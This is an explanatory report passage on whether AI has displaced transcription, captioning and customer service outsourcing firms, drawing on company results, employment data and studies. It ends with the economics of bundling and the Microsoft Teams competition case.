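Eloundou and colleagues' scores can give different exposure levels for the same occupation. If all of an illustrator's tasks needed image tools, and so counted as E2, the occupation would have an alpha of 0, a beta of 0.5 and a zeta of 1. It would therefore be rated unexposed, half exposed or fully exposed, depending on the score used.

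No single occupation code would fit a staging company that both rents out furniture and edits photographs. Such a company could lose its editing orders to a Zillow feature while its furniture rental business stayed busy.

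## Has AI displaced transcription companies?

Transcription covers several services, and AI has affected them differently. The number of medical transcriptionists had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT existed. AI-Media, a listed captioning company, has lost much of the revenue from its older services but now sells automatic captions. Otter, which sells meeting notes, kept growing after Microsoft, Google and Zoom added similar features to their products. Court reporters show little sign of losing work so far.

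### Meeting notes

Few companies ever paid someone to transcribe ordinary meetings. A participant took notes, or nobody did. Automatic transcription therefore largely created a new market, and the suppliers most at risk in it are software companies such as Otter, whose product joins a video call as a participant, transcribes the conversation and emails the result.

Video-call software companies soon offered something similar. Microsoft announced live transcription with speaker attribution in Teams meetings (Chhabra, 2021), Google added transcripts to Meet (Google, 2022), and Zoom added AI functions, including meeting summaries, to its paid accounts (Zoom, 2023).

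| Product | Announced | What existing customers got |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | 23 March 2021 | Live transcripts in US English that name each speaker, in four business and enterprise plans; more plans by 29 June 2021 |
| Google Meet | 11 October 2022 | Transcripts saved as a Google Doc |
| Zoom | 5 September 2023 | AI meeting summaries at no extra cost with paid accounts |

Chhabra gave no error rate but warned against relying on the transcripts in "life-altering situations". Google warns in its help pages that Meet transcripts in languages other than English are not accurate.

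Google charged separately for AI note-taking until January 2025. It then stopped selling its AI add-ons, included their features in its business and enterprise plans, and adjusted the prices (Google, 2025). Constellation Research's *Google Workspace drops Gemini add-on charge, raises business, enterprise plan prices* (2025) lists note-taking among those features. According to Crouse's *Google Workspace Plans See Price Hike as Gemini AI Expands* (2025), plan prices rose by a few dollars, replacing a separate charge of $20 or $30.

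Otter grew even though, by March 2025, Teams had included transcripts for four years and Meet for more than two. That month, Otter announced in *Otter.ai Breaks $100M ARR Barrier and Transforms Business Meetings* that its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) had passed $100 million. Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, puts the figure at $81 million at the end of 2024.

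Sacra's *Otter at $100M ARR* estimates that Otter has more than 25 million users and that about 3% of them pay. That would be roughly 750,000 people paying an average of about $130 a year. Otter works in Zoom, Meet and Teams, so it suits people who use more than one of them. Many office workers use it on individual accounts, according to UC Today's *The AI Colleague Who Never Forgets* (2025), so their employer's choice of meeting software does not determine whether they subscribe.

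The $100 million figure came only two months after Google dropped its add-on, too soon to show any effect. UC Today was still citing that figure in December 2025, so Otter's growth after March is unknown. Otter now promotes tools that draw on years of a customer's conversations, and its chief executive, Sam Liang, says in *Otter.ai evolves from AI notetaker* that individual meeting notes "were never the destination". This shift may mean that plain transcripts have become harder to sell, although growing software companies add products too.

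Other companies sell notes for conversations that take place away from a computer, where the transcript button in Teams is little use. Plaud sells a small recorder for $159 to $189 and subscriptions for $99 to $240 a year. Sacra's *$250M/year Granola for plumbers* estimates that Plaud's annualised revenue reached about $250 million in September 2025, up 83% in a year, with demand from health care, field sales and law.

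### Captions

Broadcasters buy captions partly because federal rules require them. Trained captioners used to type or dictate the words as people spoke, and some still do. The Australian company AI-Media sells captioning services, automatic captions called LEXI, and encoders, which insert captions into a video signal.

The table combines AI-Media's *FY26 Results* (2026) with its results for the previous year, *AI Technology Suite Drives Growth* (2025). Amounts are in millions of Australian dollars for years ending in June.

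| Revenue | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 23.8 (calculated) | 15.4 (calculated) | −35% |
| Software subscriptions | 24.0 (calculated) | 34.1 | +42% |
| Hardware and other technology | 17.1 (calculated) | 10.7 (calculated) | −37% |
| Total | 64.9 | 60.2 | −7% |

Services revenue had already fallen by about a quarter in the year to June 2025, so it has more than halved in two years. AI-Media says it planned the reduction because services earn lower margins. A planned reduction is still consistent with displacement of human captioners, since the company is moving to software that does the same job.

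Subscription revenue rose by A$10.1 million, more than the A$8.4 million that services lost. On these figures, total revenue fell because hardware sales dropped. AI-Media's half-year report, *Recurring Revenue Scaling Rapidly* (2026), links lower revenue partly to a new generation of encoders that the company supplies as a service. If AI-Media counts those fees as subscriptions, some of the subscription growth is revenue that would previously have been counted as hardware sales.

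Software also costs less to deliver. Gross margin rose from 69% to 73%, so gross profit fell only about 2%, from roughly A$44.8 million to A$43.9 million. In its full accounts, AI-Media (2026) still reported a loss of A$4.2 million, about two and a half times the previous year's, and attributed its weaker operating earnings mainly to the decline in services.

AI-Media lost revenue from one way of making captions but kept all of its 20 largest customers for a fifth year. Its results do not include a price per hour of captions or an error rate, so readers cannot tell from them whether broadcasters now pay less for the same output.

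Other suppliers may have fared differently. Verbit sells captions and transcripts, and Rev runs a marketplace where freelancers transcribe recordings. Both are private, and AI's effect on their revenue and on the earnings of Rev's freelancers is unknown.

A freelance transcriber's hourly earnings depend on whether fees fall faster than the time the work takes. Suppose a freelancer earns $40 for transcribing an hour of audio, which takes four hours. If a machine draft cuts the work to an hour and a half and the fee drops to $12, hourly pay falls from $10 to $8. Hourly pay would rise if the fee stayed above $15.

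### Medical records

In 2001, medical transcriptionists listened to doctors' dictated reports through a headset and typed them up, pausing the recording with a foot pedal (Shniper 2001, *Medical transcriptionists*). Now speech recognition software usually writes the first draft, and the transcriptionist corrects it against the recording (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Medical Transcriptionists*). Translation changed in much the same way with post-editing.

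The number of medical transcriptionists has fallen by more than half. The first count below comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*, and the next two come from later editions of the same survey. Wagedex's *Medical Transcriptionist Salary* reproduces the 2025 count.

| May of | Medical transcriptionists | Average yearly change since previous count |
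|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 90,380 | |
| 2020 | 49,530 | −3.9% |
| 2022 | 48,680 | −0.9% |
| 2025 | 41,550 | −5.1% |

About 85% of the fall had happened by May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. Speech recognition probably caused much of it, but the job counts alone are not enough to separate its effect from those of offshoring and doctors typing their own notes into electronic records. The decline since 2022 has been only slightly faster than the average before 2020. The apparent pause between 2020 and 2022 may be sampling error, because the 2020 count has a standard error of nearly 2,400 jobs.

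The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the occupation will lose only another 4% of its jobs, or 1,900, between 2025 and 2035, while total employment grows by 3.5% (*Employment Projections*, 2026). The occupation lost about 7,100 jobs in the three years to May 2025, so the projection implies that the decline will nearly stop. The agency assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace and adjusts conservatively for new developments, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. The 4% figure therefore looks more like a cautious minimum than a best guess.

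The counts are a poor guide to how transcription companies fared because most of these workers are employed elsewhere. Doctors' offices employ 39% of them and hospitals 11%. Another 30% work in administrative and support services, which include transcription companies and temporary staffing agencies.

Newer products skip dictation and draft a note from the conversation between doctor and patient. Sacra estimates that Abridge, which makes one of them, reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue in May 2025, up from about $10 million a year earlier. Some of that money probably replaces spending on transcription, but much of it may be for notes that doctors used to type themselves.

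Nuance, which Microsoft owns, sells competing software. Epic, which supplies patient-record systems to hospitals, has added its own note-taking functions. Neither company's revenue from these products is known. The Abridge figure is also too old to show how a separate product fares now that Epic's record system can write notes.

### Court records

A court reporter attends a trial or a deposition (sworn testimony before trial), records every word and supplies the transcript. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners* counted 17,700 jobs in 2024 and projects the same number in 2034. Median pay rose 7.6% to $72,420 in the year to May 2025, against 3.0% for all workers, but pay is a poor guide to displacement. The median for medical transcriptionists also rose 7.6%, and the median in a shrinking occupation can rise without anyone getting a raise if the lowest-paid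 people leave first.

Half of court reporters and captioners work in state and local government, where there is no outside supplier to displace. About a quarter are self-employed, and 21% work for business support companies. Freelancers typically charge by the hour to attend proceedings and by the page for extra copies of a transcript, so software that speeds up typing doesn't necessarily reduce their attendance fees.

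Many states require court reporters to hold a licence or professional certificate, which typically involves a written test and a speed test with strict accuracy standards. The transcript becomes the official record, so it has to be exact. Reporters can also ask a witness to repeat an inaudible answer, which software working from a recording cannot do.

Mistakes in medical transcription can harm patients, but transcriptionists do not need a certificate, and a doctor reviews and approves each report. The doctor can therefore let software write the draft and check it personally. In a trial, by contrast, the judge and two opposing sides need a record that none of them made, and without a reporter it may be unclear who vouches for it. Certification, and the liability that comes with it, seem to protect the work from automation better than accuracy requirements alone.

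This inference rests on two occupations with very different customers. Courts depend on public budgets and may be slower to change than clinics. Licensing rules also vary by state and by method of recording, so the protection they provide is uneven.

The job count can also stay steady while the method of transcription changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people who operate digital recorders as court reporters, and O*NET's *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners* lists "Digital Court Reporter" among the job titles. If a court replaced a stenographer with a recorder operator who corrects a software transcript, the total would stay the same, but a stenography firm that held the court's contract could lose it.

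### The scores and the outcomes

GPT-4's ratings in the Eloundou study ranked court reporters above medical transcriptionists, but medical transcriptionists have lost far more work so far. Frey and Osborne, and Felten and colleagues, both put the two occupations in the right order. GPT-4 may still have been right that software could halve the time court reporters spend on their tasks, since the rating takes no account of licences. Mouchel and colleagues gave court reporters a much lower score in the version fitted to how people use Claude, which is closer to what has happened.

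NY AI Career Navigator's *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners*, an unofficial prototype for job seekers, puts the occupation in the fifth of New York jobs most exposed to AI but shows its employment growing over the next decade. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own ratings, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. They combine five sources, including the Felten and Eloundou scores, and come with a warning that they are not forecasts.

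The more serious problem with applying the scores to companies is that court reporters and captioners share one occupation code, so they get the same score. Services revenue at AI-Media, a captioning company, has more than halved, while court reporting appears stable. Otter fits no occupation, because it sells software and its customers were mostly taking their own notes.

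## Has AI displaced customer service outsourcers?

Customer service representatives in the United States have been losing jobs since about 2023, so a high exposure score is accurate for the occupation. Outsourcers, which run call centres and chat support for other firms, have lost much less. TP (formerly Teleperformance), one of the two largest, still earns slightly more from customer care each year. Its heavy losses are in content moderation, where staff check what people post online.

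### Employment in the United States

About 2.9 million Americans work as customer service representatives. Levanon estimates that their number grew by 3.2% a year in 2015–19 and shrank by 4.2% a year in 2023–25, relative to the average job and adjusted for industry. He attributes the fall to chatbots and self-service websites, which answer questions that staff used to answer. The number of general office clerks, whose work is harder to write down as a procedure, barely changed. Offshoring and over-hiring during the pandemic could also explain part of the decline.

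Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) covers 18 occupations, totaling about 10 million jobs, that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI. Their combined employment fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Customer service representatives had some of the largest losses. These figures come from the same federal survey that Levanon used, so they do not independently confirm his result.

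Not every score predicted the decline. Frey and Osborne's score for customer service representatives was in the middle of their range. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the occupation in the highest of four exposure categories in 2026, but by then the decline was under way. TechInformed points out that web developers are in the same category. Yet the bureau expects the number of web developers to grow by nearly 4% by 2035 and the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs.

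The projected loss of 141,800 jobs over ten years looks mild next to Levanon's rate, which implies a loss of about 120,000 jobs a year. His rate is relative to the average job, so the actual loss is smaller when total employment is growing. Even after adding back 0.8% a year for that growth, the occupation would lose 141,800 jobs in about a year and a half.

### Call centres in the rest of the world

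A worldwide job count helps to separate automation from offshoring, because a job that moves abroad stays in the total. Worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). In Revelio's data, headcount fell year on year in each of the latest eight quarters but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009.

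This works out at about 2% a year, roughly half the rate Levanon found for the US occupation. The gap is consistent with offshoring having caused part of the American decline. The two figures are not strictly comparable, though, because many customer service representatives work outside call centres, in shops and banks for example.

Revelio found that the decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment followed the same trend as other office work until ChatGPT's launch, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. Of the call centre workers there who changed jobs, only 10.8% moved into better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

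Outsourcing employment has so far grown in the Philippines, one of the main destinations for offshored calls. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that contact centre and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, by the industry association's count. *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) contrasts this growth with Sam Altman's forecast that customer support jobs would be "totally gone". Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is helping the offshore industry expand, as Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*.

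Both counts can be right. The association's count includes firms that do accounting, claims processing and other office work for foreign clients, while Revelio counts call centres. As a trade body, the association also has a reason to present its industry as healthy. Even if call centre work is growing in the Philippines, other countries could be losing more of it than the Philippines gains.

### TP's results

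TP reports its figures both as published and like-for-like, meaning without the effect of exchange rates and acquisitions. The figures in the table come from TP's *2025 Annual Results* (2026) and *2026 first half results* (2026). The margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, before restructuring and certain other costs. It is usually lower in the first half of the year.

| TP | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
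|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €10,280m | €10,209m | €5,116m | €4,883m |
| Like-for-like change | | +1.0% | +1.5% | −1.7% |
| Operating margin | 15.0% | 14.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% |

Teleperformance's headcount barely changed in 2025. Stock Analysis' *Teleperformance SE (EPA:TEP)* (2026) lists 446,716 employees at the end of the year, 664 more than a year earlier. The rise of about 85,000 in 2024 probably came mostly from the company's purchase of Majorel, a rival.

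Content moderation, which TP calls Trust & Safety, accounts for the fall in revenue in 2026. Without it, revenue would have grown by 1.7% in the first half of 2026. On these figures, TP earned roughly €160 million less from moderation than in the same six months of 2025. The company blames tougher competition and faster automation, which reduced the volume of work. As recently as its 2025 results, TP was reporting new moderation contracts in Latin America and rising volumes in South-East Asia.

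Customer care, TP's largest line of business, grew by a low single-digit percentage in the first half of 2026. Growth picked up in the third quarter, according to ABC Bourse's *TP ajuste son objectif de chiffre d'affaires 2026* (2026), even as total revenue fell 1.2% like-for-like. So the business that matches the exposed occupation is growing, while the shrinking one employs content moderators, who have no detailed occupation of their own in the federal classification.

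Offshoring also reduces TP's revenue. In its first-quarter statement, TP (2026) named the shift to offshore delivery as one cause of lower sales, along with slow starts on new contracts. If a client moves 1,000 hours of work from a centre that charges $30 an hour to one that charges $15, TP's revenue from that work halves even if call volume stays the same. TP may make as much profit on the cheaper hours, so falling revenue doesn't always mean the business is in trouble.

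TP's stable margin in the first half of 2026 excludes €109 million of restructuring costs. With them included, it would have been 11.3%. The margin in its main outsourcing business fell from 11.0% to 10.5%, but higher profitability in specialised services such as interpreting offset this. TP attributes most of the fall to wage inflation in Latin America and to exchange rates.

TP presents AI as an opportunity. In March 2026 it replaced its founder as chief executive with Jorge Amar, who had led McKinsey's digital customer care practice. It is also cutting costs, partly with AI, and now expects to save €150–170 million a year. ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance)* (2026) reports that TP had about 1,400 AI projects by September, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The company has not shown how much revenue these projects bring in.

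Investors are more pessimistic. TP's shares fell from about €130 at the end of 2023 to €55.12 on 19 June 2026, which valued the company at €3.2 billion, about four times its adjusted net profit for 2025. Such a low price suggests that investors expected profits to shrink, although TP's €4 billion of debt also lowers the price. The shares recovered to €80.80 by early November. TP then cut its 2026 revenue forecast from growth of 0–2% to a fall of 1.5–2.5%, and the shares fell 15.77% in a day, according to ABC Bourse's *TP avertit sur son chiffre d'affaires de 2026, l'action s'effondre* (2026). On 30 November UBS lowered its target price by 42% because it feared a lasting decline linked to AI, according to BFM Bourse's *Teleperformance décroche, UBS craint un déclin durable lié à l'IA*.

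### Concentrix and TaskUs

Revenue has also fallen slightly at Concentrix, TP's closest rival in size. StockStory's *CNXC Q3 Deep Dive* (2026) reports sales of $2.45 billion for the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, down 1.2%. Adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation were 14.8% of revenue, but the operating margin was −37.1%, a loss of about $900 million, compared with +5.9% a year earlier. A gap that wide usually comes from a write-down, probably here of the value of past acquisitions. Concentrix expected slightly lower sales in the next quarter, about 3% below what analysts had forecast.

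Concentrix's shares lost more than half their value in 2024. Investors had a reason besides AI to sell, since the company had borrowed heavily to buy Webhelp, a French competitor, when interest rates were high.

TaskUs, an American outsourcer with about 59,000 employees at the end of 2024, grew faster than either. It reported revenue growth of 7.6% in 2024, to $995 million, and 17% year on year in the third quarter of 2025. Much of this growth came from preparing and checking data for AI developers. In October 2025, shareholders rejected a buyout offer of $16.50 a share from the founders and the investment firm Blackstone. But according to Revelio Labs, TaskUs's chief executive has said that AI agents, which can carry out a task in several steps, could cut the cost of customer support by 25–50%. If clients keep those savings, companies like TaskUs will lose revenue.

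### Firms that replaced support staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. It said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, cut the time to resolve a query from 11 minutes to under 2, and reduced repeat enquiries by 25%. The company expected this to add $40 million to its profit that year. Teleperformance's shares fell sharply the next day.

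Most of the 700 agents worked for Klarna's outside customer service suppliers, so the suppliers lost the work. This is business displacement for an outsourcer, although one client of this size matters little to a company with more than 400,000 staff.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. It began recruiting people for remote, flexible work so that customers could always reach a human. This was only a partial reversal. In November 2025 Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than in 2024, and had saved $60 million.

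Marc Benioff, chief executive of the customer-management software company Salesforce, said on a podcast in 2025 that it had cut its own support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. AI agents were then handling about half of its customer conversations. The company said it had moved hundreds of the affected staff into other roles. Salesforce sells the same kind of agent to its clients, so Benioff had a commercial reason to emphasise the cuts. In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce was changing its AI product to make the agents follow more fixed rules, because language models had proved less reliable than executives had hoped.

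In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The finance workers' union challenged the decision, arguing that call volumes were rising. In August the bank withdrew the redundancies and admitted that it had not properly considered whether it needed the roles.

The jobs at stake at Salesforce and the bank were in-house, so no outsourcer lost a contract. Companies or unions chose to publicise these cases, so they cannot show how often automation succeeds.

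### AI as an assistant to agents

The best-known study of AI in a call centre tested software that helps agents rather than replacing them. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. The tool read each chat as it happened and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. It used a GPT model that had been trained on past chats, especially those of the best agents.

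The company ran a small randomised pilot in 2020, then gave the tool to agents in stages that were not randomised. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used difference-in-differences to compare agents who had the tool with agents who did not yet have it. The result would overstate the tool's effect if managers gave it first to teams that were about to improve anyway.

Agents with the tool resolved 15% more cases an hour on average. An earlier version of the paper estimated a gain of 14% overall and 34% for new and low-skilled agents. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Customers were politer and asked for a manager less often, and fewer agents left the job.

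A 15% rise in cases per hour means each case takes 13% less time (1 − 1/1.15), far short of the 50% cut that Eloundou and colleagues require to call a task exposed. But the tool predates ChatGPT, and current systems can close many cases without an agent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI makes inexperienced staff more productive, but weak evidence about how many staff a call centre needs today.

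The gain for new staff is especially useful to an outsourcer because call centres constantly hire beginners. But whether the company keeps that gain depends on how it bills.

### Billing by the hour and by the resolved case

Who gains from automation depends on whether the contractor charges by the hour or by the resolved case. Suppose a contractor handles 100,000 cases a month for a retailer. Its agents resolve 2.5 cases an hour, so it needs 40,000 hours. It charges $15 an hour and spends $10, which gives it $600,000 in revenue and $200,000 in profit. Charging $6 per resolved case would give it the same revenue and profit.

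Suppose AI either helps the agents work 15% faster, as in the field study, or resolves 40% of the cases on its own at a cost of $0.50 each, while the other cases take as long as before. The retailer pays for the AI if the contractor bills by the hour, and the contractor pays for it if it bills by the case.

| Monthly result for the contractor | Hourly: revenue | Hourly: profit | $6 a case: revenue | $6 a case: profit |
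|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $600,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Agents 15% faster | $522,000 | $174,000 | $600,000 | $252,000 |
| AI resolves 40% of cases | $360,000 | $120,000 | $600,000 | $340,000 |

Under hourly billing, the retailer gets all the savings, and the contractor loses 40% of its profit in the last example. The contractor therefore has little reason to introduce AI and may prefer to leave that to the retailer. If the contractor bills by case instead, it gains from every case that software closes, until the contract comes up for renewal.

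At renewal, the retailer can compare the price with the cost of buying the AI itself and paying for agents' hours. This would cost $380,000 ($360,000 for agents and $20,000 for AI), or $3.80 a case. If the retailer bargains the price down to that level, the contractor's profit is $120,000, the same as under hourly billing. The contractor is better off than it was before AI only if it keeps the price above $4.60 a case. Charging by the case instead of by the hour therefore delays the loss, and prevents it only if the client cannot easily run the AI without the contractor.

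Software companies also charge businesses directly for resolving customer service cases. Intercom launched an AI agent called Fin in 2023 at $0.99 for each case it resolved. A contractor charging several dollars for a simple case would struggle to compete on price.

Billing by case also moves the risk of hard cases to the contractor, and AI usually handles the easy ones first. If the remaining 60,000 cases took twice as long, the agents would need 48,000 hours, and the contractor's profit would fall to $100,000 at $6 a case, compared with $240,000 under hourly billing. The contract must also define "resolved", because when a customer gives up on a chatbot, the case may appear resolved until they call back. This is why Klarna's early figures for repeat enquiries matter.

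Outsourcers have moved only part of their business to this model. At TP, work paid by results (sales, debt collection and customer retention) and back-office services together brought in just over 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026. They grew by a mid-single-digit percentage, faster than customer care.

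## What happens to a separate supplier when an established product adds the same function?

A separate supplier usually has to cut its price, and sometimes loses customers, when a product those customers already use adds a good enough version of the same function. Zoom's meeting summaries, Zillow's staging button and Chrome's free translation all put this pressure on separate suppliers. They are examples of integration, which means building an AI function into a product that customers already use. They are also examples of bundling, because one price covers the whole product and the added function costs the user little or nothing extra.

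### Who profits from an invention that is easy to copy

The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Within six years it had lost its lead to later entrants, and in the eighth year it left the business. The economist David Teece used this case in a 1986 paper on why inventors often earn little from their inventions. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, Teece explains that a firm also needs complementary assets, such as distribution, manufacturing and after-sales service, to make money from an invention. If a patent or trade secret protects the invention, the inventor has time to build or buy these assets. If rivals can copy it, the profit tends to go to whoever already has the assets. Royal Crown sold the first cola in a can and the first diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost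 immediately and took away its advantage.

Some complementary assets are easier to get than others. A running-shoe company can use a factory with general-purpose equipment, whereas Mazda's rotary engine needed specialised repair workshops. A company that sells meeting notes can easily rent servers, but access to the meeting's audio, the calendar and the list of participants is harder to get because the company that makes the meeting software controls it.

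Teece adds that these assets matter little while firms are still trying out different designs, but become critical once buyers settle on one and competition shifts to price. This may explain why separate AI suppliers can grow quickly at first and come under pressure later.

Most AI functions are fairly easy to copy. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) noted that legal protection is often weak in digital businesses and that much deep-learning software is free. A firm that uses this software therefore needs something else of value, such as good training data or a distinctive product. Teece's cases are illustrations, so they do not show how often inventors lose. Some inventors do keep their lead. Intel invented the microprocessor and still had a leading position more than 30 years later.

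### Why sellers add functions to a bundle

Bundling can raise revenue even when the seller has no rivals. The economist George Stigler described how in 1963, according to *Bundling Information Goods* by Bakos and Brynjolfsson. Suppose one buyer would pay $10 a month for transcription and $2 for translation, and another would pay the reverse. Sold separately, the two products bring in at most $20 a month, with each buyer paying $10 for one of them. A $12 bundle sells to both buyers and brings in $24.

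| Offer | Functions sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Each function at $2 | 4 | $8 |
| Each function at $10 | 2 | $20 |
| Both functions together at $12 | 4 | $24 |

The buyers value each function differently, but both value the pair at $12, so the seller can charge them the same price. Bakos and Brynjolfsson show a similar effect in large bundles, even when buyers' tastes for the different functions are unrelated. Most buyers like some functions and ignore others, so their total valuations vary less, relative to the average, than their valuations of any one function.

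The bundle's advantage shrinks if each function costs money to supply, because the bundle in the example supplies four functions instead of two. At $2 per function, bundling and separate sales both earn a profit of $16. At $3, separate sales earn $14 and the bundle earns $12.

Adding a function to an existing product can be less profitable with AI than with ordinary software, because running a model costs something each time, whereas a copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing. Bakos and Brynjolfsson calculate that if buyers' valuations are spread evenly between zero and $100, bundling two functions is more profitable than selling them separately only while each costs less than about $14 per customer. For a very large bundle, the limit is about $41. If 99% of customers have no use for any given function, even $0.41 is too much. Incumbents should therefore be quickest to add AI functions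 that are cheap to run and useful to many customers, such as meeting summaries. They have much less reason to include certified legal translation, which few customers need and a person has to check.

### What the bundle does to a rival's price

A buyer who values a separate supplier's product at $10 a month will pay up to $10 for it. If an established product the buyer already has adds the same function at no extra charge, and the buyer values that version at $7, they will pay at most $3 for the separate one, because that is how much more it is worth to them. The supplier's product is as good as before and still the better of the two, but if it costs $4 a month to run for each customer, the supplier can no longer serve this buyer at a profit.

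The limit is higher if the buyer can save money by giving up the built-in version:

highest price = value of separate version − value of built-in version + saving from giving up the built-in version

Integration makes the built-in version more valuable, because software that already has the recording and the guest list saves the user some work. Bundling means buyers pay for the function whether or not they use it, so they save almost no money by leaving it unused.

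The effect also varies between customers. Suppose a supplier has 100 customers who each pay $10 a month. Eighty of them value the built-in version at $7, while the other 20 value it at only $1 because they use several meeting programs and want all their notes in one place.

| Supplier's response | Customers | Revenue | Profit if each customer costs $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the built-in version | 100 | $1,000 | $800 |
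| Cut the price to $3 | 100 | $300 | $100 |
| Charge $9 | 20 | $180 | $140 |

With no running costs, the supplier would do best to charge $3. It would keep every customer but lose 70% of its revenue, so the loss would not show up in its customer numbers. With running costs of $2 per customer, it would do better to charge $9 and lose 80 customers. This makes Otter's continued growth easier to understand, since many of its users probably resemble the 20 who would stay.

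Economic models suggest the damage can go further. In *Bundling and Competition on the Internet* (1999), Bakos and Brynjolfsson show that a firm with a large bundle can add a product and take most of the market from a company that sells only that product. It can even drive that company out of business. The bundle can also keep out newcomers with better products or lower costs. In *Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (2004), Nalebuff finds that a firm with market power in two goods gains more from making entry harder for a one-product rival than from the pricing advantage in the $12 example. Bakos and Brynjolfsson's results depend on very low running costs, so they apply better to transcripts than to AI functions that use a lot of computing power.

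### Evidence from Amazon and JD.com

Online retail offers good evidence on how a platform's owner competes with the firms that sell through it. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, sampled 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013. By April 2014, Amazon itself was selling 4,852 (3%) of them. It tended to choose products with higher prices, stronger sales and better reviews, so it seems to have been seeking profitable products more than trying to improve on poor ones.

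Zhu and Liu then compared the products Amazon had started selling itself with similar ones it had not. Prices were about the same, but buyers paid an average of $1.84 less for shipping on the products Amazon sold, and those products ranked much higher in sales. Their original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to have stopped offering them. Sellers who had faced Amazon's entry also cut their range on the site by 24.1% relative to other sellers. The data do not include sellers' revenue or profit, so the size of their losses is unknown.

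Amazon was less likely to enter where selling took more effort. The odds of entry fell by about 10% for each extra customer question that sellers answered per month. Zhu and Liu contrast Amazon with Intel, which mostly avoids competing with companies that build devices around its chips. Those companies must invest heavily in products that work only with Intel's technology, and they would invest less if they expected Intel to take their market. A start-up that puts a simple AI function on top of someone else's software probably has more in common with Amazon's sellers than with Intel's partners.

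A platform owner may not always hurt outside sellers by competing with them. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, in which the company's entry into a product group was associated with higher prices and revenue for outside sellers. But JD.com entered only 18 of nearly 2,300 groups in the month studied, too few to show that its entry caused the increase.

These studies cover physical goods, which a retailer cannot include in every order for free. A software company can add a function for all its customers at once, so the effect on separate suppliers could be larger.

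### The Microsoft Teams case

Microsoft Teams handles messages, calls and video meetings. Microsoft included it by default in Office 365 and Microsoft 365, the subscriptions that give businesses Word, Excel and Outlook. Slack, which sells a separate messaging product, complained to the European Commission, the EU's competition authority. In June 2024 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Microsoft had been illegally tying Teams to its other programs since at least April 2019.

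According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*, including Teams by default gave it an unfair advantage in distribution, and limits on how well rival products worked with Outlook and Word reinforced that advantage.

In September 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Microsoft and closed the case without finding that Microsoft had broken the law. Microsoft must offer its suites in Europe without Teams at a lower price, let competing products work with its programs, and let customers take their Teams messages elsewhere. The commitments run for seven years, or ten for those on compatibility and moving data. Microsoft also decided to align its suites and prices worldwide with the commitments. Slack and a second complainant, alfaview, withdrew their complaints.

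The price gap between the suites is what a buyer saves by giving up Teams. After hearing from interested companies, Microsoft widened the gap on some suites by 50%. In the earlier example, a $2 saving would raise the most a rival could charge from $3 to $5, and a $3 saving would raise it to $6.

The Commission took the mechanism seriously, but it did not publish an estimate of the revenue Slack or others lost, so the case does not show how much damage the mechanism did. The remedy also came more than six years after the alleged tying began, a long time for a small supplier. It offers little to transcription companies, because a customer who keeps Teams still gets its transcripts.

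In July 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was investigating whether Microsoft misled Microsoft 365 customers when it added its Copilot assistant and raised prices (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). One question is whether Microsoft obscured a cheaper plan without Copilot. Customers who do not know about that plan do not realise they could save money by giving up Copilot, so they have less reason to pay for a rival.

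A separate CMA investigation covers Microsoft's business software, which the CMA says has more than 15 million commercial users in Britain. In October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would bring it under stricter supervision. The CMA also plans to examine whether other AI suppliers can compete with Copilot on equal terms (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). A decision is due in February 2027 (The Next Web, *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft*).

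### Why some incumbents hold back

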